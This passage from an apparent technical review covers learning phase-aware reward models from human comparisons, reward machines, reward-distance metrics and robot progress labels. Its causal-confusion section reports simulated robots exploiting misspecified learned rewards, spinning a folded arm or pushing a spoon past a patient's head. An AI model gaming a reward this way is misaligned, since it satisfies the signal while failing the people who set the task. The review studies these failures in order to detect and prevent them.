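Early and colleagues also swapped the return labels of up to half the runs in every task except Lunar Lander. With one exception, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the skip-connection model did as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels. The exception was the error in step rewards on the Timer task, where wrong labels had an erratic effect. Random swaps are a fairly mild test, because raters who consistently overlook a missing key would give the model a false rule to learn.

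### Learning from human comparisons with a transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did train a reward model with memory on human comparisons. They replaced the sum of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum:

$$U=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,r_t$$

The reward $r_t$ depends on every step of the clip up to $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including the steps after $t$. If all the weights equal 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the formula reduces to the usual one.

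The model is a transformer, a neural network that combines information from different positions in a sequence. One layer produces a summary for each step, using only that step and earlier ones. The next layer turns each summary into a reward and calculates how strongly every step in the clip attends to every other step. A step's weight is the average attention it receives, and the weights in a clip add up to 1.

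The researchers tested the model on fixed datasets of behaviour from three kinds of simulated task. A four-legged robot had to cross a maze, one- and two-legged robots had to move forward, and a robot arm had to lift a cube or put a can in a bin. The researchers compared the clips themselves, each 100 steps or three seconds long, and gave between 100 and 1,000 answers per dataset.

One of the baselines was the skip-connection LSTM of Early and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues adapted to learn from comparisons. The table gives average scores. For the mazes, walking and hopping, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. For the arm, scores are success rates in percent.

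| Task | True reward | Memoryless | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer beat both baselines on average in each group, but memory alone didn't always help. With the robot arm, the LSTM did worse than the memoryless model. On one can-placing dataset, its success rate was 30.5%, compared with 47.5% for the memoryless model.

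The arm tasks have the most obvious phases, since the arm must grasp the object before moving it, yet Preference Transformer improved on the memoryless model by only about two percentage points on these tasks. Perhaps memory helped little because the current state already showed whether the arm was holding the object. The raters' instructions also partly specified the order of the phases, since raters were to favour the clip that did better at catching the object and consider how far the object moved only if the two clips were almost tied.

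The large improvement in the mazes doesn't prove that people's choices depended on history. In a separate test, a program chose between maze clips by adding up a memoryless reward, and Preference Transformer still scored 50.0, compared with 26.3 for the memoryless model and 39.0 for the LSTM. The paper suggests that access to the history helped Preference Transformer produce a reward that was easier to learn from. Preference Transformer also differs from the memoryless baseline in its weights and network, so the scores don't isolate the effect of memory.

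The double backflip is better evidence for memory. The researchers used 300 comparisons to train a simulated hopping robot to turn over twice in each jump. The robot's posture can look the same during both rotations, so the reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already completed in that jump, much as the Key task needs a record of one earlier event. Preference Transformer learned the behaviour, and a memoryless reward model failed.

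#### Do high weights mark the phases?

Kim and colleagues plotted the rewards and weights for two clips from the large maze. The weight rose sharply when the robot turned right towards the goal in the successful clip, and when it flipped over in the failed one. They conclude that the weights capture events critical to the rater's decision, and they provide videos with further examples.

However, high weights don't reliably mark new phases. A turn towards the goal could start a new phase, but flipping over is a failure that can happen in any phase. A routine grasp might start a new phase without much effect on the rater's choice. The weights in a clip always add up to 1, so even a clip that shows only one phase will have some steps with above-average weights, unless all the weights are equal. The weights also don't show which phases must come first or how much credit each one deserves.

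The agent doesn't receive the weights either, and trains on $r_t$ alone. The comparisons, however, constrain the product of $w_t$ and $r_t$. Suppose one model gives every step in a 100-step clip a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.01. Another gives one critical step a reward of 2 and a weight of 0.5, and every other step a reward of 0. Both give the clip a weighted total of 1, so they make the same prediction about it. But the first model rewards the agent at every step, while the second rewards it only at the critical step.

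The memory is also short. Preference Transformer scores each new step from the latest 100 steps, the length of a training clip. If the agent picked up the key 150 steps ago, that event is no longer in the input. A longer input alone wouldn't solve this, because raters who watched three-second clips gave no information about events more than three seconds apart.

Later models mostly address unreliable labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses a transformer to encode a set of preferred runs and estimates rewards from similarity to that set, so a single wrong comparison has less effect. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a general shift from memoryless rewards to models that read sequences, and proposes a mixture of several reward-learning components because raters in a large dataset may use different criteria. This could matter for phases if some raters reward reaching the cup and others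 care only about the shelf. Both methods still need comparisons that contain information about earlier phases.

### Reward machines

A reward machine stores the past in a form that is easier to read than the lists of numbers in an LSTM or a transformer. It is a finite automaton with a small, fixed set of states, which can stand for the phases of a task. It moves between states when certain events happen, and each move produces a reward.

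*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) describes a treasure hunt in which an agent should find a map, hire a guide, collect the treasure and sell it to a jeweller. Doing this in order earns 10, 70, 95 and 180 points. If the agent goes from the map to the jeweller and then to the treasure, it earns 10, 0 and 0. A reader can see the order of the phases and the partial credit for each directly in the reward machine.

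A machine for the cup task could have states for "not at the cup", "beside the cup", "holding the cup" and "cup on the shelf". Dropping the cup would move the machine back to an earlier state, so the machine can represent lost progress. The engineers have to supply the list of events and a way to detect each one. If the detector for "grasped the cup" fires too early, the boundary between phases will be in the wrong place, however good the comparisons are.

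Rens and colleagues learned their machines from numerical rewards. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to learn one mostly from comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, sends a teacher two kinds of query. In a preference query, the teacher says which of two sequences of events ends in a state with the higher value, or that the values are equal. In an equivalence query, the teacher checks whether a complete machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence that the machine gets wrong, along with that sequence's true value.

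#### Learning the key machine

In the Key task, for example, K means entering the key zone and T means entering the treasure zone. A sequence has a value of 1 if the agent ends up at the treasure with the key, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm is given the possible events and values in advance.

REMAP first compares the empty sequence, K and T. All three have a value of 0, so the teacher calls them equal. The simplest machine that fits has one state, and we assume REMAP guesses a value of 0 for that state. REMAP submits this machine in an equivalence query, and the teacher rejects it and returns the sequence KT, which has a value of 1.

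The algorithm now compares more sequences. K still ties with the empty sequence, but adding T to both breaks the tie, because KT has a higher value than T. The agent must therefore be in a different state after K than at the start, even though the two states have the same value.

| Events so far | Value now | Value after entering the treasure zone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| K | Low | High |
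| K, T | High | High |

Every longer sequence matches one of these rows. For example, T alone matches the first row, because an agent that has visited only the treasure is no better off than at the start. The algorithm builds a three-state machine, and the teacher accepts it.

Comparing possible continuations revealed the hidden phase. Two histories belong to the same phase if every continuation has the same value after both. In principle, this definition also works for human raters. The earlier check, which uses pairs of runs that differ only in the first phase, would also show whether raters treat "has the key" as a phase.

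Raters who give credit for future prospects would make this easier. They would immediately prefer K to the empty sequence, because the key makes the treasure worth reaching. REMAP would then need a third value for the state with the key, so the machine would record partial credit for it.

#### What the equivalence queries add

Comparisons alone can't show that the machine is complete, because after any finite number of them, a longer sequence might still reveal another phase. Comparisons also give only the order of the values. The equivalence queries supply the missing sequences and the numerical values, which ordinary comparison data don't include.

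Hsiung and colleagues prove that, with this help, REMAP always finishes with the correct machine, and that no smaller machine is correct. If the machine has $n$ states and there are $v$ possible values, REMAP needs at most $n+v-1$ equivalence queries. This limit is 4 for the key machine, and the example used 2. For a fixed list of events and values, the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to $mn^2\ln(mn^2)$, where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample.

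A teacher who can't check a whole machine can test it on random sequences instead. To be 95% sure that the final machine is wrong on at most 5% of sequences, the teacher needs 74 sequences for the first check and slightly more for later ones. Four checks would take 380 sequences. The teacher still has to know the true value of each sequence, so this version also needs more than comparisons.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in simple grid worlds, such as collecting coffee and mail and delivering them to a room. The version with exact equivalence queries always found the right machine. The version with random checks found it more often as the number of samples increased. The exact version used about $0.21N\ln N$ comparisons for $N$ different sequences, or roughly 1,460 for 1,000 sequences.

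The teacher in these experiments was a program that never made mistakes. If human raters were wrong 5% of the time, about 73 of those 1,460 answers would be wrong. A single false preference between two equivalent histories could make the algorithm add a phase that doesn't exist, and contradictory answers could leave it with no machine that fits. Asking each question several times would help, but raters would have to give several times as many answers. The paper lists inconsistent answers and more realistic models of preference as future work.

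#### When raters judge the total

REMAP assumes that the teacher judges only the state in which a sequence ends. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) extends the method to teachers who compare total rewards, with or without discounting. This makes phases harder to identify. Suppose run A has a higher total than run B both before and after each takes its final step. A's lead may have grown or shrunk, so the comparisons don't show which final step earned more. Comparing each run with its own shorter version doesn't show this either if both final steps earned a positive reward.

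The new algorithm, QUINTIC, has to guess which rewards are equal, build a machine from the guess and test it with an equivalence query. If the guess is wrong, it goes back and tries another. QUINTIC found all 25 machines in tests, but the search was sometimes very slow. How often noisy raters chose each option would show how A's lead changed, but these algorithms don't use that information.

If engineers already have the right automaton, they can instead use it to generate comparisons between clips. *RLAF* (2025) does this and trains a reward model on the comparisons. It proves that the agent's policy will be close to the best one if the comparisons are consistent, the reward model can express the task and the agent explores enough. This supports the idea that comparisons can carry history-dependent information to a reward model, but the information about phases comes from the automaton,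 not from human raters.

### What memory costs

A reward model with memory can represent more tasks, but it can also fit the same comparisons in more ways. On a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, a memoryless reward has 500 values to learn. Adding a record of whether the agent has the key doubles that to 1,000. If the reward can depend on the full history, it can have a different value for each of the almost 10 million sequences of ten actions from a single starting square. Any realistic dataset covers only a tiny fraction of these sequences.

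Memory also makes the timing of rewards more ambiguous. Whole-run comparisons already allow potential shaping based on the state, and a model with memory can use potentials based on the entire history. In the Key task, such a model could count the steps the agent spends at the treasure and give all the reward for them at the end of the run. It would still predict every whole-run comparison as well as the true reward does. A memoryless reward based on position couldn't keep that count.

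A reward model may also store the wrong information. Suppose that in the dataset, all the agents that collected the key started on the left and all the others started on the right. A model that stored the starting side would then fit the comparisons as well as one that stored whether the agent had the key. In the Key task, Early and colleagues' best model clearly separated agents with the key from those without it, but its hidden state also varied with the agent's horizontal position, which reflected the two starting zones. This did no obvious harm in their tests, but a hidden state can evidently contain information unrelated to the phase.

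The hidden state might reflect how the rater judges rather than what is happening in the task. If raters give too much weight to the end of a clip, a model with memory can learn that bias and pass it on to the agent. Early and colleagues argue that the model should include such biases so that it can interpret the labels correctly, but leave open whether the agent should act on them.

Short clips can also leave out events that the model needs to remember. If a clip begins after the agent has picked up the key, the model's memory starts empty, so it has no evidence of the key. A rater who saw the earlier part of the run may still give the agent credit for having it. The model would then receive contradictory labels for clips that look identical to it. Engineers can avoid this by giving the model the same earlier steps that the rater saw. If the rater didn't see them either, the comparison can't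 show how the key affects the value of the treasure.

For these reasons, the memory should be as small as the task allows. If engineers can detect a phase reliably, adding it to the state is safer than training a network to infer it. When detection is harder, phase labels can help, and some robot models combine them with memory. REMAP keeps the memory small by searching for the machine with the fewest states. This relies on an assumption about the task, since a larger machine could also fit the raters' choices.

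The dataset also needs runs that distinguish between the possible explanations. For the Key task, these include all four kinds of run in the first table and runs that visit the treasure before the key. Each kind should include runs from both starting zones. If an agent rarely produces one kind, engineers can steer the agent through or around the key zone before it reaches the treasure, then ask raters to compare the resulting runs.

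## Testing whether the learned reward follows the phases

Even with enough memory and well-chosen comparisons, a reward model can learn something other than the phases. Engineers usually test the model on held-out comparisons, which are pairs that raters judged but that were not used in training. The model's accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it gives the higher return to the run the rater chose.

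### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose the robot must also wipe the shelf before placing the cup. In 90% of the held-out pairs, one run succeeds and the other fails. In the other 10%, both runs end with a clean shelf and a cup on it, but in one run the robot wiped first, and in the other it placed the cup and then wiped around it. Raters always choose the run with the right order.

Suppose 90% of the test pairs compare a success with a failure, and the other 10% compare two runs that differ only in order. A model that scores only the outcome gets every success-against-failure pair right. It gives equal returns to two runs that differ only in order, so breaking those ties at random gets half of them right on average. Its expected accuracy is 95%, although it has learned nothing about order. A model that judged outcomes correctly but always favoured the wrong order would still score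 90%.

Rater mistakes make the total accuracy even harder to interpret. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and the outcome-only model scores 90.5%. If all the labels are correct, the outcome-only model scores 95%, so a reported accuracy of 95% could come from either model.

Accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to the test pairs, and warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the agent's behaviour differs from that in the benchmark. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two sizes of a reward model for language models predicted human preferences about equally well, but the larger one was clearly better for reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues likewise found that accurately ranking successes above failures doesn't ensure useful step-by-step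 rewards.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of reward models that pass the accuracy test but then fail in use. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour raters want.

The researchers used simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They produced runs of varying quality by mixing an expert policy with random actions. A program then used the true reward to label every pair of runs, which gave 52,326 comparisons in the largest dataset. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 separate runs. The table gives the results for the largest dataset, averaged over three training attempts.

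| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction correlated with success. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, so the agent folded its arm and spun. The same reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test pairs, which contained no spinning.

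The scratching task comes closest to having phases. The robot has to touch the right spot, then move far enough from its last point of contact without pressing too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to tell whether this had happened, including some from the previous step, but more data and larger networks didn't help. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. This supports giving the model an explicit phase signal when engineers can detect the phase.

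Missing information was even more harmful. In one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view, so the missing information was needed only for learning the reward.

A later paper, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), isolates the misleading feature more cleanly. Its simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, and the researchers then swapped the colours for the test. On the picking task, accuracy fell from 98% to 54% when the model received numerical measurements, and from 83% to 17% when it received images. Since 17% is far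 below chance, the image model was mostly following colour. The drop varied between tasks, and accuracy on pushing stayed at 99% with numerical measurements.

More comparisons with the same colour scheme helped the ordinary models only slightly. Hwang and colleagues had more success by attaching a reason to each choice ("the cube is larger") and training the model to base its prediction on features that match the reason. When they trained on two tasks together, this method raised accuracy on picking with swapped colours from 60% to 82% with measurements, and from 17% to 71% with images. A program supplied both the choices and the reasons, so it is unclear how well the method would work with people's explanations.

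The problem also occurs with text. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a model to pick the odd one out of five foods, where four always came from one category, such as fruit. The rule "choose whatever isn't fruit" works perfectly on that training data, but on other categories the model often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

In a task with phases, elapsed time is probably the easiest shortcut for a reward model to learn. Successful runs go from reach to grasp to placement, so a score that rises with time fits many comparisons. Held-out pairs from the same dataset contain the same pattern, so testing on them won't reveal the shortcut.

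### Tests for each meaning of learning the phases

A better test set changes one thing at a time. The table gives tests for the cup task, matched to the four meanings of "learning the phases".

| What it tests | Runs to compare | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality within a phase | The same run with a firm grip and with a grip that lets the cup tilt | The firm grip gets the higher return about as reliably as raters choose it | The returns are equal, or their order depends on the cup's colour |
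| Order | Wiping before placing, wiping after placing, and not wiping | Wiping first gets the highest return | All three get the same return |
| Partial credit | Runs that stop before reaching, after reaching and after grasping | The gaps in return match the raters' choices | The gaps are zero, or much too large |
| Partial credit over time | The same run with the cup held for 0, 5, 10 and 20 extra seconds | The return stays level or falls | The return rises with every extra second |
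| Boundaries | Step rewards and the frame where people say the grasp begins | The reward changes close to that frame | It changes elsewhere, or only at the end of the run |

Engineers should report accuracy separately for each row that uses pairs. The outcome-only model scores about 50% on the order pairs, and a small sample is enough to show this. If the pairs come from different scenes, a model that guesses gets at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time. Raters must judge the same pairs, because a model shouldn't fail for ignoring a difference that raters also ignore.

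These runs are best recorded with a real or simulated robot, for example with a person steering it. Editing existing videos takes less work but is less reliable. As Nie and colleagues point out, repeating or reversing the frames of a good demonstration can't produce failure states that the demonstration never contained. A reversed video of a robot lifting a cup, for example, doesn't show the cup lying on its side after a fall.

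#### Checking partial credit

Accuracy depends only on which run has the higher return, so the test for partial credit should use how often raters choose each run. If one run stops after reaching, another stops after grasping, and raters choose the second 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that their returns differ by 1. A hundred answers would give that percentage to within about 9 points, so the plausible differences run from roughly 0.6 to 1.5.

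The robot should actually stop in these runs. If the recording cuts off instead, raters may give credit for what the robot seems about to do.

Having the robot hold the cup for longer tests whether the reward encourages lingering. A similar pause at the start of the run, before the robot reaches the cup, tests whether the model uses elapsed time as a shortcut. If the score rises during that pause, the model is tracking time rather than phases.

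#### Checking the boundaries

The people who mark the phase boundaries should be different from those who labelled the training data. Otherwise a labeller's habit, such as counting a grasp from the moment the gripper touches the cup, would appear in both the boundaries and the training data and make the model look more accurate than it is. The people marking the boundaries also shouldn't see the model's scores.

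At least two people should mark each run, because the disagreement between them sets a realistic standard for the reward. Nie and colleagues compared a language model's annotations of 8,146 robot runs with independent human annotations. The two agreed on the main type of event, such as a stall or a loss of progress, in 88% of the runs. If two annotators usually place the start of a grasp within five frames of each other, a reward that changes within five frames of their marks is accurate enough.

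Recent robotics papers make this kind of comparison. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) checks whether predicted values fall when a robot has to retry something. One version of the model was trained on targets with drops inserted by hand around each retry, but the drops it predicted on new runs were often weak or in the wrong place. *SARM2* (2026) compares predicted progress with key frames from a robot folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. *RoboValue* (2026) is a benchmark built around simulated and real diagnostic runs.

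Failed runs are particularly useful for this test. Liang and colleagues report that their model's predicted progress levels off or oscillates when the robot stalls, falls sharply when the robot drops or spills something, and stays low throughout when the robot smoothly carries out the wrong task.

A reward model can fail the boundary test and still be good enough for training. Comparisons of whole runs don't determine when rewards occur within a run. If raters choose by regret, every efficient step gets the same score, so the reward need not change at a boundary. Failing this test mainly means that engineers shouldn't use the step scores to monitor which phase the robot has reached.

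### Distances between reward functions

In a simulated benchmark the true reward is available, so researchers can compare the learned reward with it. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both changes.

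EPIC first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn at random and $A$ is a random action. Shaping that gives state $s$ a potential of 2 lowers the reward for every step out of $s$ by 2. It also lowers the average $R(s,A,S')$ by 2, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The other terms cancel the potential of $s'$ and any constant in the same way.

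The second step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiplier, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward. Like the bounds on data, this limit depends on coverage. If the chosen steps leave out those that the best policies take, the limit becomes too loose to be useful.

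Tien and colleagues found that the choice of steps can reverse the result. On behaviour from the training data, a larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one, with a distance of 0.210 against 0.233. On the behaviour that agents learned, it was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. A distance of 0.707 means that the larger model's reward had essentially no correlation with the true reward on that behaviour.

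The standard form also uses random pairs of states, so it needs scores for steps that can't happen, such as a cup jumping from the table to the shelf. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on such steps because it was never trained on them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that takes account of how the environment responds to actions. Suppose a grasp works half the time. One reward gives 2 points for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, while another gives 1 point for every attempt. Every policy has the same average return under both. EPIC can treat these two rewards as different, but STARC doesn't. One version replaces each reward with

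$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')-V^\pi(s)\big]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when following some fixed policy $\pi$. This is the advantage of the action, as defined earlier. STARC then rescales the two sets of advantages to the same size and measures the distance between them.

A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no guarantee of this form. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

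Estimates are less accurate in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, with the shaped copy closest and the opposite reward furthest.

Neither distance measures when in a run the agent receives credit. Rewards A and B from the cup example give credit at different times but differ only by potential shaping, so the distance between them is zero. Reward C, which lets the robot keep its points for an unfinished task, has a positive distance from both. EPIC and STARC can therefore detect an error in partial credit that changes the ranking of policies, but they can't replace the boundary test.

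### Training a policy and scoring each phase

The most direct test is to train an agent on the learned reward and see which phases it completes. Training searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so it can expose faults that a fixed set of test runs would miss, such as the spinning arm.

A single success rate doesn't show which phase failed. Suppose that in 100 runs the robot reaches the cup 90 times, grasps it 45 times and places it 40 times. Overall success is 40%, but the robot completed 90% of the reaches, 50% of the grasps it was in a position to attempt and 89% of the placements. The problem is clearly in the grasping phase, while the placing phase is fine even though most runs never finished it. This distinction matters in Lunar Lander, where most of the agents learned to land but not to hover.

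The rate for each phase should count only the runs that got that far. *RePO-VLA* (2026) applies this rule when testing how robots recover from errors. It starts scoring recovery only after confirming that something has gone wrong, so a robot can't get credit for recovery just by being better at reaching. If no run gets as far as a grasp, the test can't show whether the reward for placing is right.

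Poor results may also be due to the training rather than the reward, which Gleave and colleagues call a false negative. The agent may never have found a successful grasp while exploring, especially if the reward arrives only at the end. Tien and colleagues checked for this by comparing the learned return of the agent's runs with that of an expert's runs. In the reaching task, the failed agent scored 45.0 and the expert 3.4, so the problem was the learned reward. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent scored 191 and the expert 816, so the agent had failed to find behaviour that the learned reward rated much more highly.

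For the cup task, an engineer could make the same check by steering the robot through a good run and scoring it with the learned reward. If that run scores higher than the agent's runs, the engineer should improve exploration or start some training runs with the cup already in the gripper, which would also test placing separately. If the agent's failed runs score higher, more training will make the problem worse. Those runs should go to the raters, because they show what the earlier comparisons left out. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the training data, but its performance got worse.

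*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that better policy performance doesn't by itself show that a reward tracks progress faithfully. A reward can also have faults that the test environment never exposes. Suppose the robot should put the cup back on the table when the shelf is full, but the learned reward is higher for dropping it on the floor. The robot will still place every cup correctly as long as the shelf has room, so the engineer should also run the test with the shelf full.

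## Adding phase and progress labels in robot tasks

If a reward model fails these tests, more comparisons of the same kind may not help, because they may lack the same information. Robotics engineers often label moments within a run. A phase label records which part of the task the robot is doing. A progress label records how much of the task is complete, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

Comparisons of whole runs don't determine the potential used in potential shaping, but progress labels can supply it. Engineers then reward the robot for the change in progress at each step, so a robot that keeps holding the cup gains nothing. If the robot also gets a correct reward for finishing, wrong progress labels don't change the best policy. They can still slow learning badly, which matters when training on a real robot lasts half an hour.

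### Elapsed time as progress

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time. In a successful run of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$, so nobody has to watch the video. Liang and colleagues label their expert demonstrations this way.

Suppose two robots put a cup on a shelf. The fast one spends 40 frames reaching, 20 grasping and 40 placing. The slow one fumbles and spends 140 frames reaching, then grasps and places as quickly as the fast one.

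| Moment | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the cup | 40/100 = 0.40 | 140/200 = 0.70 |
| Holding the cup | 60/100 = 0.60 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| Cup on the shelf | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two robots are in the same position when they start to grasp, but one gets a label of 0.40 and the other 0.70. A model that is given only the current scene, and trained on both runs equally often, will learn to predict the average, 0.55. More runs like these won't remove the disagreement. The 100 wasted frames also account for half of the slow run's labeled progress, so the model learns to treat fumbling as progress.

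In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold T-shirts. The time needed to flatten a shirt varies widely, and they report that the same fully flattened shirt could get an elapsed-time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Elapsed time doesn't work as a progress label for failed runs, because the last frame would get a label of 1 even if the robot had dropped a cup on the floor. Training only on successful runs gives the model no examples of falling progress. A common workaround is to play part of a successful video backwards and give it falling labels.

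### Labelling the phases first

Chen and colleagues use elapsed time to label progress only within each phase. They divided T-shirt folding into sub-tasks with plain-language names, such as "flatten the T-shirt out". Annotators watched each video and recorded the frames where each sub-task started and ended. The team excluded runs that lacked part of the sequence or had serious mistakes, such as the arm hitting the table hard.

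Let $\bar\alpha_k$ be the share of a run that phase $k$ takes up, averaged over the dataset, and let $\tau_t$ be the fraction of the current phase that has elapsed at frame $t$. If frame $t$ falls in phase $k$, its progress label is

$$y_t=\bar\alpha_1+\dots+\bar\alpha_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t$$

Reaching takes up 40% of one cup run and 70% of the other, so its average share is 55%. Grasping averages 15% and placing 30%. Both robots now get a progress label of 0.55 beside the cup and 0.70 once they hold it. For T-shirts, the average shares were 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it to the centre, 25% for flattening, 55% for folding and 10% for putting it away. A fully flattened shirt therefore gets 0.35 in every run.

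People mark the phase boundaries in these labels, but the partial credit still depends on elapsed time. Folding takes up 55% of the scale because it takes 55% of the time, and nobody judged whether a flattened shirt is about a third of the way to a folded one. Labels within each phase also rise with time, so the slow robot's fumbling still counts as steady progress towards the cup. The model also gets little training on phase order, because every run in the dataset contains the full sequence and none shows a robot skipping a phase.

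#### Predicting phase and progress together

The SARM model takes as input the first frame of the run and eight later frames, taken one second apart. One network estimates the probability of each phase, and a second network then estimates how much of the most likely phase is complete. If the model estimates that a robot is halfway through grasping the cup, the formula gives 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.63.

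Apart from the first frame, the model's memory therefore covers only about eight seconds. Chen and colleagues doubled that time by spacing the frames two seconds apart instead of one, but the model then judged robot runs less accurately, perhaps because it missed events between frames. It was also less accurate when they spaced the frames half a second apart.

The team trained the model on 500 runs labelled with the five phases above and 200 others labelled with eight finer phases, holding back a tenth of each set for testing. They also tested it on 36 runs by a real robot, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. A fixed rule assigned each run to one of these three outcomes based on the model's predicted progress. For example, a run counted as a success if its final predicted progress was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6.

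The main comparison was with ReWiND, an earlier model that learns from elapsed time and reversed video. SARM also trains on reversed video, except in one version.

| Model | Mean squared error on demonstrations | Robot runs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 27 of 36 |
| SARM without reversed video | 0.008 | 30 of 36 |
| SARM | 0.009 | 35 of 36 |

The robot runs are a better test than the demonstrations, because the demonstrations contain almost no failures and the error on them is measured against the kind of label SARM was trained on. Leaving reversed video out of training made no difference on demonstrations, but the model then overlooked failures on the real robot. In one failed run, the robot had nearly finished folding a shirt when it crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway. SARM's predicted progress fell, while ReWiND's was high at the end.

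Phase labels helped less on a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack. SARM classified 30 of 36 robot runs correctly, compared with 28 for ReWiND.

#### Folding T-shirts with a real robot

Chen and colleagues then used the reward model to choose which demonstrations a robot should imitate. For each moment in 200 hours of recorded folding, they compared the predicted progress with the prediction 25 actions (a little under a second) later. Moments followed by a gain of more than 0.01 got full weight in training, those followed by a drop got none, and the rest got a weight in between.

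They trained four policies, all starting from the same general-purpose robot policy, and tested each one 12 times per task.

| Training data | Fold from flat | Fold from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weight | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10/12 | 8/12 |

Every policy picked up the shirt and moved it to the centre of the table in all 12 trials, so the policies differed only on the longer tasks. Keeping the fastest demonstrations helped with folding but not with flattening, where the robot has to judge when the shirt is flat enough.

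The comparison between SARM and ReWiND is the most informative about phase labels, because the two policies used the same demonstrations and the same weighting rule. The result is suggestive but not conclusive. A gap as large as 8 successes to 3 would arise about one time in ten even if the policies were equally good, and the two reward models differ in design as well as in labels.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Chen and colleagues used SARM's rewards to improve a policy in a simulated task where an arm reaches for a cube and lifts it. They compared it only with a policy that kept imitating demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards based on phase labels work better than other rewards.

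#### Rewards that rise in steps

REDS, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues introduced in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), also learns from demonstrations divided into sub-tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, its reward steps up from one sub-task to the next and trends only mildly upward within each. On the cup task, such a reward would clearly mark the grasp but give the robot little guidance as it reached for the cup.

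REDS identifies the current phase by checking which sub-task description best matches the image. Chen and colleagues argue that this becomes unreliable when descriptions are similar, as with "grab near side and fold" and "grab far side and fold" in their own finer list for T-shirts. In their tests, REDS had a mean squared error of 0.036 on demonstrations, four times SARM's. Its score on the robot runs is unclear, because they report 0.16 but their breakdown by type of run adds up to 27 correct out of 36, which would give 0.50, the same as ReWiND. These figures also come from a competitor, and REDS is designed to produce output that rises in steps, so it will do badly when the target is a smooth line.

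### Phases that several tasks share

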